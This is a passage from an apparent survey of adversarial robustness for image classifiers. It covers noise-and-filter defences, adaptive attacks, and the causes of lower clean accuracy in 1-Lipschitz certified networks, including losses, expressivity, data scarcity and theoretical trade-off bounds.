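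| noise, then filters | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| single-step adversarial training | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Smoothing alone does almost nothing at this budget, as expected from the argument about differentiable blurs. Adding it to noise raises accuracy by 7 points under EoTPGD, a larger gain than smoothing gives alone, which Stalder and colleagues call supralinear. About half of the combination's apparent robustness under APGD disappears when the attacker averages over the noise. APGD also does less damage than FGSM in three of the five rows, including the one for adversarial training, where random noise can't be the cause. APGD was probably a weak attack here because it ran for only 10 steps.

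EoTPGD used 50 steps but only two noise draws per step. Averaging two draws reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of 1.41, so more draws might lower the measured accuracy further. Applying 50 rounds of filtering at test time instead of 10 raised accuracy under EoTPGD to 30.8%, still well below the accuracy of adversarial training.

The supralinear gain from combining noise and filters was absent on Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Filters alone raised accuracy under APGD at about 4/255 from 10.9% to 27.0%. Noise alone raised it to 38.2%, and adding filters after the noise gave 37.9%.

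The method does best when combined with adversarial training. A wide ResNet with 28 layers, trained on 20 million generated images, had 64.40% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding noise and filters raised this to 73.08% and slightly improved clean accuracy. When AutoAttack averaged over the noise, accuracy was 70.9%, so part of the gain remains under an attack that accounts for randomness. The largest network, with 82 layers, reached 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the best earlier result without changes to the network after training. Stalder and colleagues report that their network ranks second under AutoAttack among the RobustBench entries. With averaging it reached 73.00%, slightly below Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which has no noise to average over and 3.6 points more clean accuracy. Training the 82-layer network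 took about 35% of the computation that Bartoldson and colleagues used.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on their own defence. It computes gradients on an image filtered without noise, on the grounds that the noise averages to zero. But a bilateral filter isn't linear, so filtering a noise-free image doesn't give the average of the filtered noisy images. In a flat area without noise, neighbouring pixels have the same brightness, so the filter gives them full weight for brightness. With noise, two neighbours typically differ by about 0.25. The first filter's brightness scale is 0.1, so that difference reduces a neighbour's weight to about 0.04. The attack therefore treats the filter as a much stronger blur than it is when noise is added.

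Under the standard attacks, the advantage of noise and filters grew at budgets above 8/255, but under the custom attack it did not. Stalder and colleagues attribute that extra advantage to gradient masking by the bilateral filter. At the usual budget, the defence added at least 5.5 points under every attack they tried, which they take as a sign that much of the gain is real.

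## Why does limiting sensitivity cost clean accuracy, and must it?

The best 1-Lipschitz network trained without generated images reaches 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 93% for an unconstrained ResNet-18. Researchers have attributed the gap to the training loss, the layers, the amount of training data or the classification task itself.

### Sharing out a limited margin

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radii of two images from different classes add up to at most the distance between them. If the images are close together, the loss determines which of them gets the larger radius.

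Suppose a classifier has one score f(x), and predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is the size of the score. To keep the example simple, let each image be a single number. Nine images of class A lie at 1, eight images of class B lie at 0, and one unusual image of class B lies at 0.9. Here are two possible scores:

| Score | Correct | Correct and certified at 0.141 |
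|---|---|---|
| x − 0.95 | 18 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| x − 0.5 | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The first score classifies every image correctly, but certifies the nine A images only to a radius of 0.05. The second misclassifies the unusual B image but certifies all the others at the required radius. No 1-Lipschitz score can certify both the A images and the unusual B image at that radius, because they are only 0.1 apart.

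Suppose the training loss is log(1 + e^(−τM)), where M is the margin and τ is a multiplier on the scores (one over the temperature described earlier). At τ = 1, the total loss is 9.30 for the first score and 8.97 for the second, so training selects the second, which is the robust one. At τ = 100, the total is 0.07 for the first and 40 for the second, so training selects the first, which is the accurate one. Both scores satisfy the same Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues accordingly describe the losses in this field as ways of allocating a fixed margin budget.

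### The constraint or the loss?

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that the Lipschitz limit does not reduce accuracy. They note that rescaling the scores can make any network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. They also prove that if two classes are some distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz network can separate them without error. To show that such networks can learn complicated boundaries, they trained one on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it had memorised 99.96% of them.

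The limit does change how the loss behaves. An unconstrained network can keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up its weights. On MNIST, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Scaling up the weights has the same effect as raising τ in a 1-Lipschitz network, so the usual setting of τ = 1 works very differently for the two kinds of network.

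Béthune and colleagues work out both extremes. As τ grows, the loss comes closer to counting errors, and training favours accuracy. As τ shrinks, the loss becomes approximately

log 2 − τM/2,

which rewards an extra unit of margin equally on every image, whether the network classifies it correctly or not. Training then maximises the average margin, with misclassified images counting as negative. The result can have close to 50% accuracy on two classes, even if the classes don't overlap.

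They explored the range between these extremes by training small 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks, with 0.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. For each of three losses, changing the settings to raise robust accuracy lowered clean accuracy. The most accurate network reached 88.2% on validation images, without shortcuts, batch normalisation or dropout. This account fits the experiments of Chiron and colleagues, in which a looser Lipschitz bound raised clean accuracy.

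In the clearest test, Prach and Lampert (2024, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*) changed only the loss. They divided the scores by the sum of their standard deviation and a constant t before applying cross-entropy. With t = 0, the loss doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so larger margins don't reduce it. With t = 0.1, small scores give a higher loss.

| Loss setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
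|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The same 1-Lipschitz architecture can match an ordinary convolutional network on clean images, but it loses 16 points of clean accuracy when trained for margins large enough to certify. No value of t gave good results on both clean accuracy and certified robustness.

These experiments show that the constraint itself does not cause the loss of clean accuracy, but they don't explain why large margins reduce accuracy so much on real images. In the example above, the loss of accuracy came from two images only 0.1 apart. Huster and colleagues measured the distances in CIFAR-10 and found that 95% of the images are at least 4.58, in ℓ2, from the nearest image of another class. Half that distance is about 16 times the usual test radius of 36/255, so the distances between training images rarely limit their margins at that radius.

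### Can the layers represent the right function?

Limiting the norm of every layer can rule out functions that a limit on the whole network would allow. The standard example is the absolute value |x|, which Huster and colleagues used to argue that norm-limited ReLU networks are too restricted. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves a version of this limitation for ℓ2. Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, acts on each unit separately and never decreases, as with ReLU. If the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, but |x| is not linear, so no such network can compute it.

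The researchers measured the loss of accuracy by training norm-limited networks on a problem whose exact answer is 1. Reaching 1 requires a cone-shaped function with a slope of 1 in every direction.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin (sorting in pairs) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

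Depth barely helps ReLU when there are many inputs. The effect also appears in MNIST classifiers trained with a Lipschitz limit of 10, where the ReLU network's steepest slope was only about 8, while the sorting network's came much closer to the limit.

Sorting removes the restriction, at least in theory. The proof that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output rests on a general theorem. On a bounded region, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions:

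1. For any two inputs, and any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some member of the family takes those values.
2. For any two members of the family, their maximum and their minimum also belong to it.

A single linear layer meets the first condition. For the second, we can run two networks side by side and sort their two outputs, which gives the maximum and the minimum. But this stacks their weight matrices, and two matrices that each have a spectral norm of 1 can have a norm of 1.41 when stacked. The proof therefore limits the sum of the absolute weights in each row. It leaves open whether the theorem holds for networks with spectral-norm limits, which most certified classifiers use. In their experiments, the researchers found no function that the spectral-norm version failed to approximate.

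ReLU can also work if the network has shortcuts. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* studies layers of the CPL type and starts from the identity

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

The shortcut carries x past the ReLU, so the gradient isn't lost there. Every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, so these networks can reproduce all such 1-Lipschitz functions exactly and approximate other 1-Lipschitz functions. However, the first layer computes all the linear pieces at once and may need a norm above 1. Practical networks limit that layer's norm too, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

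A second construction avoids the problem by carrying a copy of the input through the network and computing the pieces one at a time. Every part then has an explicit limit, and the width needs to exceed the number of inputs by only three, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. Both constructions produce one output, while a CIFAR-10 classifier needs ten. Brau and colleagues describe the case of several outputs as unknown. The ResNet paper gives a partial answer, since its networks can approximate functions with several outputs but need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves.

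The theorems allow networks of any depth and don't show that training finds the right weights, so a more practical test is whether existing networks can fit their training images with large margins. The ReLU networks that Huster and colleagues trained in 2018 could not, but networks with newer layer designs can. Prach and Lampert trained an eight-layer fully connected network with AOL layers for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10, without the usual random crops and flips, and set the target margin for a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. The network certified almost all the training images at that radius, but it did much worse on test images at every radius.

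### Too few images

Today's 1-Lipschitz networks have enough capacity for the available training images, but they generalise badly. Prach and Lampert's convolutional CPL network, trained with random crops and flips, certified 93% of the training images and 62% of the test images at the usual radius of 36/255.

To measure the effect of data, they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller ones to keep total computation constant. Certified accuracy rose by about 5 points with each doubling of the data, the figure quoted earlier. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the gains faded. Fully connected and convolutional networks did about equally well after long training, which is surprising because convolutions help ordinary classifiers a lot. At 5 points per doubling, going from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, or 3.2 million real images. It would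 probably take more, because accuracy on MNIST flattened as it approached 100%.

Prach and Lampert suggest that progress is so slow because a test image probably depends on only a few training images, such as its nearest neighbours. The chance that the n-th new image is one of them is proportional to 1/n, so the total over n images grows like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or roughly the logarithm of n. They also measured how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as images are added in CIFAR-10, and found that the images behave as if they filled a space of about 28 dimensions. By that estimate, the training set would need around 10³¹ images for a typical image to have a neighbour at a distance of about 1.

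Ordinary classifiers do well with 50,000 training images because they can use evidence that robust ones cannot. Prach and Lampert showed this by splitting CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained both kinds of network on images that kept only some of the components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean | 1-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 |
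|---|---|---|---|
| all 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The last 2,560 components hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone classifies 85% of the test images correctly, because it can amplify small differences freely. A 1-Lipschitz network can't amplify them, and it certified only 9% of the images it was trained on. The first 16 components vary a lot, so a network can build large margins on them, but what it learns from them generalises poorly. Training for margins therefore lowers clean accuracy by forcing a network to give up small cues that generalise well.

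Their theorem gives an extreme example of this conflict. Each input consists of many coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, followed by one tiny number. An arbitrary rule determines the label from the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny number also gives the label. A classifier that uses the tiny number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number. A classifier that applies the rule is both always right and robust, but because the rule is arbitrary, learning it requires seeing nearly every combination of the large coordinates. With 22 large coordinates there are 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 training examples are too few to learn the rule, and no learning method can achieve more than 51% robust accuracy on average.

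Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and found that those trained for large margins, with a small τ, needed fewer images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. This is compatible with the finding that large margins need more data, because these networks closed the gap by doing worse on the training images too. Their accuracy stopped improving early as the training set grew.

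### The law of robustness

Another explanation is that robust networks need to be much larger. Bubeck and Sellke proved a result of this kind, the law of robustness. As summarised in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), a model can fit its training data smoothly only if it has far more than n·d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input values. Fitting the data without smoothness takes only about n parameters.

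The argument assumes that the labels contain some random noise, and that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow.

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. On inputs that are well spread out in many dimensions, such a function is nearly constant almost everywhere. The chance that it matches the noise on n examples shrinks exponentially with n·d/L².
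2. A model with p parameters offers a choice of many functions, but the number of substantially different ones grows only exponentially with p.
3. For one of them to match the noise, p must therefore be at least about n·d/L². Equivalently, L must be at least about √(n·d/p).

For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, similar to the size of the larger certified networks. For ImageNet it is about 190 billion, roughly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt. These numbers aren't thresholds for real images, so they don't show that certified networks are too small. The law assumes inputs with a length of about 1, but a CIFAR-10 image has a length of nearly 30. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on raw pixel values therefore has L ≈ 30 under the law, and the required size falls by a factor of 900, to about 170,000 parameters. Photographs also fill far fewer than d dimensions, and their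 labels contain little noise. The small requirement is consistent with the finding that modest 1-Lipschitz networks can fit CIFAR-10 with large margins.

The law is also about fitting the training data, while the problem with certified networks is their performance on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic" open problem, and More and colleagues work on it with proofs. Let R be the average squared error on the training set and σ² the noise in the labels. If an attacker can move each input by ε, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L moves by at most L·ε, so the robust training error is at most

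(√R + L·ε)².

The error on new examples is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and L·ε = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.09, while the robust test error is at least 0.25. A smooth function that fits noise will therefore look more robust on the training data than it is on new examples.

More and colleagues then derive how steep functions must be to produce such a gap. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant L, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate as in an earlier version of the law that makes no assumptions about how the inputs are spread. For the class of functions with small errors, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget, and it depends differently on the number of examples. Both bounds are only weakly linked to practice. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and only 1.47 even with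 the estimate of 28 dimensions, so the unspecified constant in the bound matters more than the amount of data.

### Does the task force a choice?

For some tasks, no amount of data would help. In the best-known example, given by Tsipras and colleagues in 2019, the label is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. Another 900 weak features each equal 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

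A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 900 has noise of 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and the attack doesn't affect it, because a change of 0.2 cannot flip the sign of a feature of size 1.

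No classifier can avoid this conflict. After the attack, an example looks exactly like an unattacked example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets those rare unattacked examples right must get the attacked ones wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general result that every robust classifier must ignore many weak but useful features and accept lower accuracy.

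Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that a locally smooth image classifier could be both accurate and robust, because they found that images of different classes in common datasets are further apart than twice the usual perturbation budget. Huster and colleagues had made a similar argument using a function built from distances to stored images. The weakness of both arguments is that such a classifier would probably do badly on new images.

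Human vision is better evidence because, as Prach and Lampert point out, people recognise objects accurately and small perturbations don't affect them. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is less than one brightness level per pixel value, so an accurate classifier that is robust to such changes must exist. Image classification is therefore more like Prach and Lampert's example, in which an accurate and robust rule exists but is hard to learn, than the one from Tsipras and colleagues, in which no accurate rule is robust. At this radius, the loss of clean accuracy probably results from limited data and current training methods.

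That reasoning weakens as the radius grows. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that the distribution of the classes limits certified accuracy. Suppose the images of class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of class B between 1 and 2. A classifier can label every unaltered image correctly, but it can't be robust to a change of 0.1 on images within 0.1 of the boundary, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 90%. If the classes overlap, the limit is lower still. In one of the paper's experiments, a network certified 84.24% of the examples, about 1.5 points below the estimated limit. For photographs the limit is hard to estimate, because we don't know how the images are distributed. Training for a radius of 1 lowered the largest LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 16 points, and no one knows how much of that loss more data could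 recover.

### What smoothing discards

The accuracy lost to smoothing is easier to explain, because a blur removes fine detail that ordinary networks use. In photographs, the components with little variance are mostly fine patterns, so the experiment with principal components gives a rough idea of how much those patterns contribute to accuracy. An ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 94% to 91% when Prach and Lampert removed the last 2,560 components, even though those components alone were enough for 85%. Fine and coarse detail evidently carry much of the same information. Prach and Lampert did not blur the images, but a strong blur removes many of the same patterns, and several smoothing defences lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a similar few points.

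A mild blur before sampling can instead raise clean accuracy, as BlurPool did by up to 0.9 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Sampling at stride 2 damages fine patterns even without a blur. In the earlier example, it turned stripes of 0.6 and 0.4 into an even 0.6 or an even 0.4, depending on where the sampling started. Blurring first with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives 0.5 in both cases. This still removes the stripes but preserves their average, and the network doesn't have to learn from many examples that 0.6 and 0.4 can represent the same pattern.

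The gain depends on the blur removing little beyond the detail that sampling would have scrambled. Even a mild blur weakens some waves that the smaller map could have represented. Repeating the blur at many layers, or blurring around every ReLU, removes more of this usable detail. Small images may have less detail to spare. An animal's ear might be three pixels wide in CIFAR-10 and twenty in ImageNet. That would explain why FLC pooling slightly lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, although the networks and training also differed.

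A mild blur helps a 1-Lipschitz network less than an unconstrained one, because the blur reduces the distances between images and the network's later layers cannot increase them again.
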